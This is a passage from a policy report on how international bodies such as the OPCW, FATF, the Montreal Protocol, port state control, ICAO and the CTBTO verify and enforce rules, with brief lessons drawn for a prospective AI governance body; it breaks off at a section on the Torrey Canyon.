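The OPCW notifies the national authority, which alerts the company. When the inspectors arrive, staff have up to three hours to brief them on the site's layout, its safety rules and any confidential areas. The inspectors then tour the plant, question staff and compare production records with the declaration. They also look for signs of Schedule 1 chemicals. They can ask for samples but rarely do, and in 2025 the OPCW planned only six missions that included sampling.

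Companies worry mainly about trade secrets, because an inspector who sees a reactor's settings or a customer list could pass them to a rival. Managed access addresses this by letting a site hide what is irrelevant to the inspection. Britain helped develop it by running practice inspections at its own military sites. *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*, the part of the treaty's annex with the most detailed rules, allows a site to cover equipment, remove papers and log off computers. The site can also limit laboratory tests to whether a listed chemical is present, so the results do not reveal a recipe. Inspectors may pick a share of the buildings at random instead of entering them all.

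In return, the government has to make every reasonable effort to show that whatever it has hidden does not break the treaty. It might lift part of a cover, or let an inspector look into a room from the doorway. The arrangement works well when what is banned leaves a distinct physical trace, as nerve agents do. It would be harder to apply if the evidence of a breach were itself the trade secret.

Close to 5,000 industrial sites are open to inspection, so at 200 visits a year the average site would wait about 25 years. Inspectors go much more often to plants that handle Schedule 1 and 2 chemicals. For the two lower-risk groups, the Convention also caps the combined number of inspections in any one country at 20 a year, so a country with thousands of plants gets proportionally less scrutiny than one with a few dozen. India's National Authority for the Chemical Weapons Convention counted 383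 inspections between 1997 and June 2024, and the country reached the cap in 2014 and 2017.

The OPCW (2025) budgeted €82.9 million for 2026, including €33.2 million for verification. The total is less than a fifth of the nuclear agency's regular budget. The OPCW planned 210 industry inspections in 2026 and 241 in 2027, which would restore the level it aimed for before the pandemic. It employs about 500 people, including at least 53 inspectors, the number who took a training course between October 2025 and March 2026.

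### The challenge inspection

Routine inspections go to declared plants, so a government could build a secret factory elsewhere. To address this, the Convention lets one state demand a challenge inspection at short notice of any site on another's territory, declared or undeclared, public or private. The accused government has no right to refuse.

The voting rules favour the state that requests an inspection. Under Article IX, reprinted in the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding*, the Executive Council has 12 hours to stop an inspection it considers frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty. Stopping it requires the votes of three-quarters of all members, or 31 of 41, and neither the accuser nor the accused may vote. If the council falls short of that majority or does nothing, the inspection goes ahead.

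| Time | What must happen |
|---|---|
| Within 12 hours of the request | The Executive Council blocks the inspection, or loses the chance |
| At least 12 hours before the team reaches the country | The Director-General tells the government which site it is |
| By 12 hours after arrival | The government starts recording every vehicle that leaves the site |
| By 24 hours | The government accepts the requested boundary or proposes a wider one |
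| By 36 hours | The team reaches the boundary and begins to watch the exits |
| By 108 hours | The government gives access inside, under managed access |

If inspectors and the government cannot agree on a boundary within 72 hours of the team's arrival at the site, the government's version stands. The inspection can then last up to 84 hours. Inspectors reach a declared plant sooner, but at an undeclared one the government may have five days between the warning and their entry. That is enough time to move drums and wash floors, but doing so is a poor way to hide a production line, because traces of nerve agent persist and the team can inspect departing vehicles.

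As of December 2026, more than 29 years after the Convention took effect, no state has requested a challenge inspection, even though the United States has publicly accused Iran and Russia, among others, of breaking the treaty. Requesting one is risky because the accuser has to give grounds, which may expose its intelligence sources. If the inspectors find nothing, the accused state can claim it has been cleared, even if it moved the evidence before they arrived. It can also retaliate by demanding an inspection of one of the accuser's sensitive sites.

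The United States also weakened inspections at home with a 1998 law that allows the president to refuse any inspection that may threaten national security, although the treaty has no such exception. Other governments could cite that law to justify turning inspectors away.

Governments can also take the gentler step of asking each other for explanations, directly or through the Executive Council. The state concerned must reply within ten days. In 2025 Benin, Chad and Mauritania used this procedure to question Sudan about alleged chemical attacks in its civil war. By March 2026 this had led only to letters and talks. The Secretariat could not investigate on its own initiative, as the Director-General, Fernando Arias, reminded members.

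Some lawyers think governments have been too timid about requesting challenge inspections. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that the United States and its allies should have requested one in April 2018 instead of bombing sites that they linked to Syria's chemical programme. An inspection would have produced neutral evidence about those sites, though it could not have punished anyone. The longer governments go without a challenge inspection, the more serious an accusation the first request will seem. The nuclear agency's special inspection has fallen into similar disuse since North Korea refused one in 1993.

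### Penalties under Article XII

Article XII sets out the penalties in order of severity. The Executive Council first asks a state to correct a breach by a deadline. If the state fails, the Conference can restrict or suspend its rights as a member. For serious damage to the treaty's purpose, the Conference can recommend collective measures, such as trade restrictions, but each government decides whether to apply them. The Conference must take especially grave cases to the UN General Assembly and the Security Council.

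The Conference tries for consensus and, if that fails, decides by two-thirds of the votes cast. The Executive Council needs the votes of two-thirds of all its members, or 28, to decide. Russia, China and the United States can each be outvoted.

Members have still been lenient with powerful states. The Convention set April 2012 as the final deadline for destroying stockpiles, but the United States missed it by eleven years and Russia by five. In late 2011 the Conference voted 101 to 1, with Iran opposed, to require only extra reports and visits. Leniency was defensible because both countries were destroying their weapons openly and rushing would have been dangerous. Members might have been less forgiving of a smaller state that had worse relations with them.

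### Syria

On 21 August 2013, rockets carrying sarin hit Ghouta, outside Damascus, and killed hundreds of people, perhaps more than 1,400. The United States blamed President Bashar al-Assad and prepared to bomb Syria. Within weeks, Russia and the United States agreed on a plan for Syria to give up its chemical weapons, and Syria joined the Convention. The Security Council made the plan binding and said it would impose measures under Chapter VII if Syria broke it, though imposing them would take another vote.

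Syria declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, and the last of them left the country in June 2014, despite the civil war. The threat of force had secured their removal after years of diplomacy had failed. But the declaration was false, and over the following years the Secretariat identified 26 gaps and contradictions in it. By March 2026, it had resolved seven of them.

Chlorine attacks began in Syria in 2014. OPCW teams could confirm that someone had used a chemical weapon but had no mandate to say who, so in 2015 the Security Council created a joint OPCW-UN investigation to identify the culprits. Its investigators blamed Islamic State for some attacks and Assad's forces for others, including the sarin attack that killed about 90 people at Khan Shaykhun in April 2017. Russia, Assad's ally, objected that the investigators had not visited the town. That autumn it repeatedly vetoed an extension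 of the investigation, which ended in November.

Britain and its allies then bypassed the Security Council, where Russia's veto had ended an earlier investigation. At a special session in June 2018, the Conference voted 82 to 24 to have the OPCW itself identify those responsible for chemical attacks in Syria. Assad never let the new team into the country, so it worked from witnesses, samples, satellite pictures and flight data. By January 2026 it had issued five reports on seven attacks, attributing six to the Syrian air force and one to Islamic State.

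Penalties followed slowly. After the team's first report, in 2020, the Executive Council gave Syria 90 days to declare its remaining weapons and the facilities behind the attacks. Syria did not comply, and in April 2021 the Conference suspended its right to vote and to stand for the Executive Council. Asharq Al-Awsat reported 87 votes in favour, 15 against and 34 abstentions. Russia, China and Iran voted against. Newsday noted that it was the first time the OPCW had suspended a member's rights.

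The suspension did Assad little harm. His government still had not met the conditions when rebels overthrew it in December 2024. The new government let the investigators in within two months and later handed over 34 boxes of documents. More than 100 places may have had some part in the old programme, and inspectors had visited 20 of them by March 2026. Working with even a willing government could be difficult. In January 2026 inspectors reached a base near Aleppo to examine 75 undeclared gas cylinders and learned that the cylinders had gone to a scrapyard on 24 December.

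In July 2026 the Executive Council restored Syria's rights by consensus. Qatar drafted the decision and 66 other states co-sponsored it, according to Abdulghany's *The Restoration of Syria's Institutional Rights*. The 2021 decision had required Syria to complete every measure first, but members cited "a significant change in circumstances" (Reuters, *Syria regains its voting rights at chemical weapons watchdog*, 2026). Inspectors had found hidden munitions in May, and in August they verified the destruction of 42 aerial bombs (Asharq Al-Awsat, *OPCW Praises Damascus Authorities for Addressing Legacy of Assad-Era Chemical Weapons*, 2026).

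As in Syria's nuclear case, cooperation began when the government changed. The earlier investigations were still useful because they gave the new authorities a detailed list of what their predecessors had concealed.

### Russia

In March 2018 someone put a Novichok nerve agent on the door handle of the Salisbury home of Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy. He and his daughter survived, but a local woman died after handling a discarded bottle of the poison. OPCW laboratories confirmed Britain's identification of the substance but did not say who had used it. That April, Dutch intelligence caught four Russian military intelligence officers outside the OPCW's headquarters with equipment for breaking into its wireless network.

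The OPCW also confirmed a Novichok-type agent in samples from Alexei Navalny, the Russian opposition leader, after he fell ill in 2020. Navalny died in prison in 2024. In February 2026 five European governments concluded that the toxin epibatidine had killed him. Arias replied that any poison used to kill counts as a chemical weapon, and left it to member states to act. Russia denies responsibility for all of these poisonings.

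The OPCW has issued three reports confirming that samples from the front line in Ukraine contained CS, a tear gas that police may use but that is banned as a method of warfare. Ukraine collected the samples and asked only what they contained, so the reports do not blame either side. The OPCW team that names perpetrators covers only Syria, and members would have to vote to extend its work to another country. Russia has also made accusations against Ukraine, and in July 2025 it asked for a technical visit. Eight months later the two sides were still discussing the terms.

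Russia has lost status. In November 2023 it lost its seat on the Executive Council for the first time, finishing last of four candidates for three places, according to AFP's *Russia Fails To Win Seat on Chemical Watchdog Board* (2023). It failed again in each of the next three years. Its vote fell from 51 in 2025, according to TASS's *Russia unable to regain OPCW Executive Council seat*, to 46 in November 2026, according to the Ukrainian agency UNN's *Россия в четвёртый раз подряд не вошла в Исполнительный совет ОЗХО* (2026). These elections show that members will vote against a nuclear power when the ballot is secret and little is at stake. But Russia could still stand for election, a right that Syria had lost in 2021, and no government has demanded a challenge inspection in Russia.

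### Bustani and the power of the purse

The United States had put pressure on the organisation much earlier. José Bustani, a Brazilian diplomat and the first Director-General, was re-elected unopposed in 2000. He then tried to persuade Iraq to join the Convention, which would have brought in OPCW inspectors while the United States was moving towards war there. The United States accused him of mismanagement and said it had lost confidence in him.

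In March 2002 an American motion against Bustani failed in the Executive Council. The United States then called a special session of the Conference, amid warnings that it might withhold its contribution, the largest of any member. In April the Conference dismissed him by 48 votes to 7, with 43 abstentions. The following year an international labour tribunal ruled the dismissal unlawful and awarded him compensation, but he did not get his job back.

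American officials said the problem was Bustani's management, while he said it was Iraq. The timing supports him, though some other members also complained about his management. Whatever the motive, one government had removed the head of an inspectorate even though it had no veto. It had needed only a credible threat to the budget and many states willing to abstain.

The budget is still a weak point. On 23 November 2026 the current Director-General, Sabrina Dallafior, told members that a quarter of the year's funding was missing, mainly because the United States had not paid (Deutsch, 2026, *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis*). The unpaid contributions came to about €20 million. She ordered all departments to suspend operations from 1 December unless money came in, according to Sputnik's *禁止化学武器组织总干事：财务陷入困境 可能自12月1日起暂停部分工作* (2026). The reserve fund covers about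 five weeks at best.

The work in Syria is especially vulnerable to funding shortages because members chose to pay for most of it through voluntary donations. Koblentz (2026), in *Chemical Security Is National Security*, reported in October that the United States has also halted its funding for finding and destroying chemical weapons. The government in Damascus now wants the inspectors' help, but they may have to stop destroying its munitions for lack of money.

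## How do other treaty bodies enforce rules, and does it work?

The nuclear and chemical inspectorates leave most punishment to governments, which often disagree or lose interest. In other fields, governments have found ways to penalise rule-breakers without a Security Council vote. Whoever controls something the rule-breaker needs, such as a bank transfer or a berth in a harbour, can withhold it.

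| Field | Who applies the cost | What the offender can lose |
|---|---|---|
| Money laundering | Foreign banks and investors; governments in the worst cases | Payments, loans and investment |
| Ozone-depleting chemicals | The customs services of member states | Trade in the chemicals and some products containing them |
| Merchant shipping | The country whose port a ship enters | Time in port, or access to a whole region's ports |
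| Airline safety | The countries that airlines fly to | New routes, or all flights |

### Public lists and foreign banks

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) sets standards for combating money laundering and the financing of terrorism and weapons of mass destruction. The G7 countries and several others set it up in 1989, and it has about 40 members. It has no founding treaty, so its recommendations are not binding. Most governments have nevertheless promised to follow them, either as members or through one of nine regional bodies.

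A team of experts visits each country about once a decade, reads its laws and checks how banks, police and prosecutors apply them. FATF's members then discuss the findings. FATF puts a country with serious gaps on its "grey list" if the country agrees to a plan for closing them. It can put a country that does not cooperate on its "black list". It publishes both lists three times a year.

FATF's *High-risk and other monitored jurisdictions* calls on members to make extra checks on dealings with blacklisted countries and, in the most serious cases, to apply countermeasures such as restricting transactions. At the end of October 2026, Iran and North Korea faced countermeasures and Burma faced extra checks, according to Newsroom America's *FATF Removes Four Countries From Increased Monitoring List* (2026).

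Grey-listing carries no formal penalty. FATF's *grey list* (2026) states that FATF does not call for enhanced checks on these countries, and that its standards do not envisage cutting off whole classes of customers. Banks may still cut customers off, because they risk heavy fines at home for handling criminal money, and dropping clients in a small market can be cheaper than investigating each one. Morse (2019), in *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing*, argues that banks and investors use the lists to judge risk, so the market punishes a country even when no government does.

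Monaco went on the grey list in June 2024. Over the next two years it gave its financial intelligence unit more staff, seized more suspected criminal property and asked other countries more often to trace assets. In June 2026 FATF judged Monaco's plan substantially complete and ordered a visit to check. It removed Monaco on 30 October, 28 months after the listing. Bulgaria, the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Ivory Coast came off on the same day. Ghosh and Strohecker (2026) reported in *FATF removes Bulgaria, Congo, Ivory Coast and Monaco from 'grey list'* that Vietnam stayed on, with a warning about slow reform.

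Most listed countries eventually make the changes. *"Black and grey" lists*, a page from SAMIFIN, Madagascar's financial intelligence unit, gives FATF's own count. By October 2024, FATF had publicly named 112 countries and territories, and 85 of them, about three-quarters, had reformed and left the process. But FATF was judging laws and institutions, so the figure does not show whether criminals laundered less money.

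### How much does a listing cost?

Economists disagree about whether grey-listing does financial damage. The effect is hard to isolate because countries go on the list when they have weak institutions, which also put off investors. Banks may also pull back during the evaluation, months before the listing.

*The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows* (Kida and Paetzold, 2021) found that capital inflows fell by an average of 7.6% of GDP when a country was gray-listed. The study covered 89 mostly emerging and developing economies from 2000 to 2017 and used lasso, a statistical method, to pick the most relevant control variables from a long list.

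*Do Warnings Change Behavior?* (Lagarda and Verastegui, April 2026) gives a much lower estimate. It combined a similar method with a test for a sudden change on the day FATF published its decision, and found that inflows fell by 1.3% to 2.6% of quarterly GDP, mainly in emerging economies and in countries very open to trade and foreign capital. After a country left the list, only 40% to 70% of the lost inflow returned, perhaps because banks are slow to rebuild relationships they have ended.

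Both studies measured flows as a share of quarterly GDP. For a country that produces $100 billion a year, or $25 billion a quarter, the newer estimate implies a loss of $325 million to $650 million a quarter, and the older one implies a loss of $1.9 billion.

Other work has found smaller effects or none. Kida and Paetzold report that Kudrle (2009) found little systematic effect on the banking business of 38 tax havens, while Collin, Cook and Soramäki (2016) found that listed countries received 7% to 10% fewer international payments but sent about as many as before. Morse had found that growth in bank inflows dropped by 15% to 16%. That result does not hold in an analysis with a fuller record of listings and a method better suited to countries listed at different times, which shows no statistically significant link between listing and bank liabilities, portfolio investment, direct investment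 or World Bank aid.

A plausible reason for the null result is that a label for a whole country adds little to the information banks already have. Banks have to consult dozens of official lists, which often conflict, and many buy detailed risk profiles of individual clients from specialist firms. Governments may therefore be reforming because they fear a loss that rarely happens.

The newest estimates are more convincing on timing, because long-standing weak institutions can't easily explain a drop on the publication date. But the results vary too much to rely on any single figure. For FATF's purposes, it may be enough that finance ministers keep believing that listing hurts their economies. An AI body that copied the method could not count on having the same reputation.

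### Trade limits on countries that stay out

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 phases out the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. The best known are chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), once common in refrigerators and aerosol cans. Governments agreed to the treaty before anyone had counted victims of ozone loss. Its drafters worried that factories would move to countries that had not joined and sell the chemicals back to those that had.

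Article 4 of the Montreal Protocol requires members to ban trade in the controlled chemicals with non-members. They must also refuse certain products that contain them, such as refrigerators. A country can stay outside the treaty and still avoid the ban by showing that it follows the limits. Customs officers apply the ban at the border, so no international body has to vote on each case.

The threat of lost trade grew as more countries joined the Montreal Protocol, because each new member was one fewer market for the countries outside. In 1987, 24 countries and the European Community signed it. South Korea, a large exporter of manufactured goods, joined in 1992, partly to avoid losing sales. By September 2009, every member of the United Nations had ratified it.

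Countries had other reasons to join besides the trade ban. Developing countries got extra years to comply and, from 1991, money from a special fund to convert their factories. Substitutes for CFCs also became cheaper than industry had predicted. Members have phased out about 98% of the controlled chemicals, but nobody can say how much of that success is due to the trade ban.

Members that miss a target get gentler treatment at first. A committee of ten governments asks for an explanation and negotiates a timetable. The full meeting of members can then offer help, issue a caution or suspend the country's rights under the treaty, including its right to trade in the chemicals.

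Russia tested this procedure in 1995, when it announced that it could not stop making CFCs by the January 1996 deadline. Over Russia's objections, the other members allowed it to export only to a group of former Soviet states and tied financial help to regular reports. In 1998 ten governments pledged $19 million to close the remaining plants. Russia ended production in December 2000, nearly five years late.

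Atmospheric scientists discovered a later breach without any inspection. In 2018 they reported that annual emissions of the banned chemical CFC-11 had risen by about 13,000 tonnes since 2012, although governments were declaring almost no production. Using measurements from South Korea and Japan, scientists traced roughly half of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese authorities searched factories and punished some producers, and by 2019 global emissions had returned to their earlier level. No other government penalised China. Exposure was enough to stop the breach, probably because foam makers were breaking Chinese law for a small profit and the state had little interest in protecting them.

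### Holding ships in port

A merchant ship flies the flag of the country that registers it, and that country is supposed to enforce the international conventions on safety, pollution and working conditions. Some registries depend on fees from shipowners, so they have little reason to be strict. Port state control helps make up for this by letting the country where a ship docks inspect it too. That country needs no permission from the flag state because the harbour is its own territory.

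The main conventions also require port officials to treat ships from non-member countries no better than ships from member countries. A shipowner therefore gains nothing by registering a ship in a country that has not ratified the conventions if the ship has to call at ports in countries that have.

European countries and Canada coordinate their inspections through the Paris Memorandum of Understanding, a 1982 agreement between maritime authorities. A shared database scores each ship by its age, type, flag, operator and past defects. High-risk ships are due for inspection about every six months and low-risk ships every two or three years.

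If an inspector finds a serious danger, such as lifeboats that will not launch, the port holds the ship until the owner fixes the problem. The owner pays for the repairs and the berth and loses income every day. Repeated detentions lead to a ban from all the region's ports for ships under flags with poor records. The ban lasts at least three months the first time, a year the second and two years the third. After that it can be permanent.

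In 2000 the authorities made about 18,500 inspections under the Memorandum and detained around 1,760 ships, or 9.5%. In 2011 they made about 19,000 and detained fewer than 700, or 3.6%, even though a new system that year was sending inspectors to risky ships more often. The rate has since stayed close to 4%. Better maintenance probably explains much of the fall, but some of the worst ships moved to other waters.

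Port control costs governments little because the inspectors already work there, the ship is within reach, and the owner of a detained ship wants it back. But port control has no effect on ships that stay away. Many old tankers that carry sanctioned Russian or Iranian oil, often called the shadow fleet, load and unload only where officials will not detain them.

### Aviation audits and national bans

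The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency with 193 member states, writes the common safety standards for air travel. Since 1999 it has audited how well governments apply them. The auditors examine each country's regulator and leave the regulator to inspect the airlines. They check whether the country has adequate laws, enough qualified inspectors and a sound way of licensing airlines. ICAO publishes scores for each area. If the auditors find an immediate risk and the government does not deal with it in time, ICAO marks the country with a red flag on its website.

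The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) audits how well countries oversee aviation safety, but it cannot ground an aircraft. Governments have that power because each controls its own airspace, and many use ICAO's audits to decide which countries' airlines to admit.

Thailand's airlines faced years of restrictions after auditors found in January 2015 that the country's regulator had licensed airlines without checking them properly. Japan and South Korea blocked new flights by Thai airlines in March, and ICAO raised the red flag in June. In December the United States downgraded Thailand's safety rating, which barred its airlines from opening American routes. Thailand created a new regulator and began re-examining its international airlines from scratch. ICAO removed the flag in October 2017, but the United States did not restore the top rating until April 2025, more than nine years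 after the downgrade.

The European Union goes further and keeps a list of banned airlines. In July 2007 it barred all 51 airlines then licensed in Indonesia after a run of accidents and poor audit results. It readmitted the national carrier, Garuda, and three others in 2009, and lifted the last of the Indonesian bans in 2018.

Microsoft's *Global Governance* (2024), a collection of expert studies on international institutions, treats the common standards of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) as useful for AI governance. These standards matter to a reluctant government largely because Japan, the United States and the European Union can refuse entry to its planes. AI models are harder to stop at a border because they can reach foreign customers over the internet, but a government can still bar a company from selling to its citizens.

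### A sensor network without a treaty in force

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 has nearly the opposite problem. Its monitoring works well, but the treaty has no legal force. It takes effect only once all 44 named countries with nuclear technology have ratified it, and nine ratifications are missing. The United States, China, Egypt, Iran and Israel have signed but not ratified it. India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023.

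The signatories did not wait. They set up a preparatory organisation in Vienna, known as the CTBTO, which spends about $130 million a year and has built most of a planned network of 321 monitoring stations and 16 laboratories. The stations use four methods:

- Seismic stations record vibrations in the ground and can distinguish most explosions from earthquakes.
- Underwater microphones pick up blasts at sea.
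- Infrasound stations detect pressure waves in the air that are too low for people to hear.
- Radionuclide stations sample the air for radioactive particles, and about half of them also look for gases such as xenon. These can show that an explosion was nuclear.

North Korea's first nuclear test, in October 2006, had a yield of less than a thousand tonnes of TNT, a small fraction of the Hiroshima bomb's. The test-ban treaty's monitoring network was only about half built, but more than 20 of its seismic stations recorded the explosion. Two weeks later, a station in northern Canada, about 7,500 km away, detected xenon consistent with the test. The network has since detected all five of North Korea's later tests.

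Because its treaty is not in force, the CTBTO can circulate data to its members but cannot send inspectors to a suspected test site. If the treaty took effect, an inspection would need 30 votes in a 51-member executive council. The organisation also cannot compel a country to keep its stations running. After an explosion at a Russian naval test site in August 2019 released radiation, several Russian stations stopped transmitting. Russia pointed out that sending the data was voluntary.

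Governments have built a worldwide system to detect nuclear tests, although several of them will not accept the ban on testing. The sensors may discourage secret tests, since a country that wants to hide one now has to keep it very small. Any penalty has to come from outside this system, as it did for North Korea.

### Do penalties make treaties more effective?

Each of these cases has its own history, so generalising from them is risky. Steven Hoffman and colleagues tried to measure the effect of treaties in general in a 2022 review in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. They searched 11 databases and sifted 24,096 records, according to Hoffman's summary in Democracy Without Borders' *Most existing international treaties do not work, study concludes*. They kept 224 studies that gave numerical estimates of a treaty's effects. About 82 had enough detail for the team to combine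 their results statistically, Hoffman explained in Nautilus' *Do international treaties work?*.

The studies measured things as different as trade and child labour, so to compare them the team converted each result to a z-statistic. This is the estimated effect divided by its standard error, the typical size of the error in the estimate. If a treaty seems to cut child labour by 4 percentage points with a standard error of 2 points, z is 2. Researchers usually call a result statistically significant when z is above 1.96 or below −1.96. One drawback is that a very large study can produce a high z for a tiny effect.

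Only treaties on trade and finance consistently achieved their aims. *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, by Poirier and Hoffman, reports no measurable benefit from treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues or security. The worst results were for the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child, which the studies associated with more child labour. One possible reason is that repressive governments sign such treaties for the diplomatic credit and face few consequences when they ignore them.

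The team then compared four features of the treaties outside trade and finance: complaint procedures, oversight, transparency and enforcement. Only enforcement, meaning provisions such as financial sanctions or expulsion from a treaty body, was associated with better results. If that holds, a treaty that only requires governments to publish reports or admit observers will probably change little.

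The comparison does not prove that penalties cause compliance, because governments may accept penalties mainly where they already intend to obey. Published studies also cover a small and uneven share of the world's treaties, and Poirier and Hoffman acknowledge that some treaties without measurable benefits had received too little rigorous study. Individual treaties can also work well in a field with a poor average, as the Montreal Protocol has among environmental treaties.

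Two further results suggest that persuasion also matters. The effects were larger when researchers measured from signing than from ratification or entry into force. Treaties from smaller forums, such as the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, a group of mostly rich countries, also did better than those from UN agencies. Large negotiations may weaken the text until everyone can accept it.

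### Who escapes punishment

A penalty written into a treaty helps only if governments are willing to use it. When states have broken the nuclear, chemical and biological weapons treaties, the response has depended heavily on how large the breach was and who committed it.

Governments tend to deal with small breaches by talking, whatever the treaty prescribes. South Korea's undeclared enrichment experiments, for example, drew only criticism. Large breaches, such as Iraq's secret programme, are more likely to trigger the formal procedure.

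The permanent members of the Security Council and their allies have almost never been punished, even for serious breaches. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a Soviet military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed tainted meat, and no penalty followed, even after President Boris Yeltsin admitted the military's responsibility in 1992. Britain and the United States negotiated an exchange of visits with Russia, but the arrangement broke down within a few years. When Cuba accused the United States in 1997 of dropping crop-eating insects from an aircraft, members of the Biological Weapons Convention held a consultative meeting that settled nothing. Cuba's evidence was weak, but no procedure existed to test the charge properly.

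A permanent member of the Security Council can also protect its friends, as Russia did when it used its veto on behalf of Assad's Syria. Alliances give much less protection outside the Council. Bulgaria spent three years on FATF's grey list despite belonging to NATO, and the United States downgraded Thailand's aviation rating although Thailand is a treaty ally. FATF even put Russia on its first blacklist in 2000, and removed it two years later after it had passed new laws. Experts prepare these decisions, the penalties are modest, and no single government can veto a port inspection or a bank's choice of customers.

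This advantage has limits. Russia was poor in 2000 and wanted foreign capital. FATF suspended Russia's membership in 2023 after the invasion of Ukraine but has not put it back on the blacklist, despite repeated Ukrainian requests. A bank loses little by dropping clients in a small economy, but cutting off the United States or China would hurt the banks, ports and exporters that were supposed to apply the pressure.

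### Should governments manage breaches or punish them?

Scholars of international law have argued since the 1990s about whether penalties deserve this much attention. Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes argued in 1993 that they do not. They held that states keep most of their promises most of the time, because they negotiated those promises to suit their interests and because breaking them damages a reputation they need. In their view, states that fall short usually do so because the text is ambiguous, they lack money or skilled staff, or changing an economy takes time.

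On this view, which scholars call managerial, sanctions are a poor remedy. They are hard to organise, powerful countries seldom face them, and they do not help a government that lacks trained inspectors. Reporting, technical help and patient negotiation should achieve more.

George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argued in 1996 that high compliance may prove very little, because governments often agree only to what they would have done anyway. The important measure is an agreement's depth, meaning how far it makes states depart from what they would otherwise have done. A deeper agreement requires a larger sacrifice and makes cheating more tempting, so it needs stronger punishment to survive.

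A simple condition expresses the logic. Suppose cheating brings a gain G. Other governments detect it with probability p, impose a penalty on a detected cheat with probability q, and the penalty costs the cheat L. Ignoring reputation and conscience, cheating does not pay if:

p × q × L > G

If the chance of detecting a violation (p) is 0.8 and the chance of punishing it once detected (q) is 0.5, a penalty must be more than 2.5 times the gain from cheating to deter it. A gain of 1 unit requires a penalty above 2.5 units, and a gain of 10 requires one above 25. Better monitoring raises p, but p cannot go above 1. If the violator can veto its own punishment, q is zero and no penalty is large enough to deter it.

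By number of cases, much of the record supports Chayes and Chayes. Thailand had too few competent inspectors, and punishment alone would not have trained more. Russia needed money to close its CFC plants. Most of the 62 members of the Chemical Weapons Convention that have only partial laws or none are probably short of lawyers and parliamentary time, since few of them want nerve gas. Help addresses the cause in such cases, although a deadline backed by a penalty makes the problem more urgent. FATF's members relied on peer review and persuasion for eleven years before they published their first blacklist in 2000, and they have kept a list since.

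For the breaches that do the most harm, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom have the better argument. Iraq, North Korea, Assad's Syria and the Soviet Union, in its biological weapons programme, broke the rules and hid it because they valued the weapons, not because they misunderstood the rules or lacked funds. Technical assistance would have made some of them better at building those weapons. Hoffman's finding that transparency and oversight showed no benefit without penalties also fits their view, but governments choose which treaties carry penalties, so the penalties may not explain the difference.

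The choice for AI would therefore depend on what a rule required. Many governments would need help to set up a competent testing laboratory or report accidents in a common format, and few would gain much by refusing. A cap on the capabilities of frontier models would be a deep agreement in Downs's sense, because it would require the leading countries to give up a commercial and military advantage. The countries most likely to break it would also be the hardest for foreign banks, ports and customs services to cut off.

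## Which international powers were created after disasters?

An AI body could use any of these methods only if governments agreed to them, and many people expect governments to agree only after something has gone badly wrong. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, published by the London policy institute Chatham House, argues that "durable governance regimes rarely emerge through foresight alone" and more often follow a systemic failure (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, March 2026). Its examples include the Chernobyl nuclear accident, the 2007–08 financial crisis and the WannaCry ransomware attack of 2017.

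The claim that international enforcement powers usually follow disasters allows for experts who saw the danger early and drafted rules that nobody adopted. It also allows for disasters that don't lead to such powers. Wilkinson and colleagues count COVID-19 as a catastrophe that produced little. A bolder version of the claim is that governments let international bodies inspect and punish only after a disaster. The strongest evidence is seven disasters from 1912 to 2020, each followed by negotiations or agreements. Because the evidence includes only disasters with that outcome, it can't prove that a disaster is necessary, but it does show which powers governments would hand over after one.

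### The Titanic

The Titanic struck an iceberg on the night of 14 April 1912, and more than 1,500 people died. Its lifeboats had room for 1,176, roughly half of those aboard. Khan (2017) writes in *The International Ice Patrol* that the planners had cut the number of boats from 48 to 16, partly because they feared that so many would alarm the passengers. British rules allowed so few, so neither the American nor the British inquiry could find anyone legally negligent.

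Proposals for common rules were decades old by then. In 1854 a collision in fog off Newfoundland killed more than 300 people, and the next year Matthew Maury, an American naval officer, proposed one-way lanes for steamships. Five shipping companies voluntarily adopted lanes in 1898. Governments discussed safety at a conference in Washington in 1889, but Britain, the leading maritime power, preferred to write its own rules and invite others to copy them.

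After the Titanic sank, Britain invited other governments to London. Delegates met in November 1913 and signed a convention on 20 January 1914, 21 months after the disaster. The Spectator (1914) marvelled that they had reached almost unanimous agreement in two months on such a technical subject.

The convention required a place in a lifeboat or on a raft for everyone aboard. According to Marine Review (1914), every ship also had to be surveyed before it entered service and every year after that. The National Archives' *The Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea (SOLAS)* also lists compulsory radios, emergency drills and an international patrol to warn ships of ice. Each government was to survey its own ships. Delegates did not want to limit the freedom of the seas, so they left the choice of route to the steamship companies, even though the Titanic had sailed into an ice field at full speed.

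The First World War began before the convention could take effect. Only five countries ratified it, and Britain reserved the right to delay enforcing parts of it until the war ended. Yet Britain, France, the United States and the Scandinavian countries passed laws to apply it, and shipowners followed many of its rules though no treaty required them to. The United States ran the ice patrol, suspending it only in 1917 and 1918. IMO's *History of life-saving appliances requirements* notes that governments carried the 1914 fire safety rules over into a new convention in 1929. The new convention took effect in 1933, according to Ships and Ports' *The International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea*, so binding international rules arrived more than twenty years after the sinking.

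Governments strengthened the system slowly. A later version of the convention (copy held by the National Library of New Zealand) allowed officials in foreign ports to check ships, the method that port state control now relies on. The 1974 version sped up amendments by having them take effect on a set date unless enough governments object (IMO, *International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea (SOLAS), 1974*).

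Under American law, the maximum fine for an American ship that goes too fast through the ice zone is still $500, as it was in 1936. Since 2017, American law has also limited the patrol's ice warnings to American ships and those of countries that help pay for it. Khan doubts that this limit is compatible with a convention meant to protect everyone at sea.

### The Torrey Canyon

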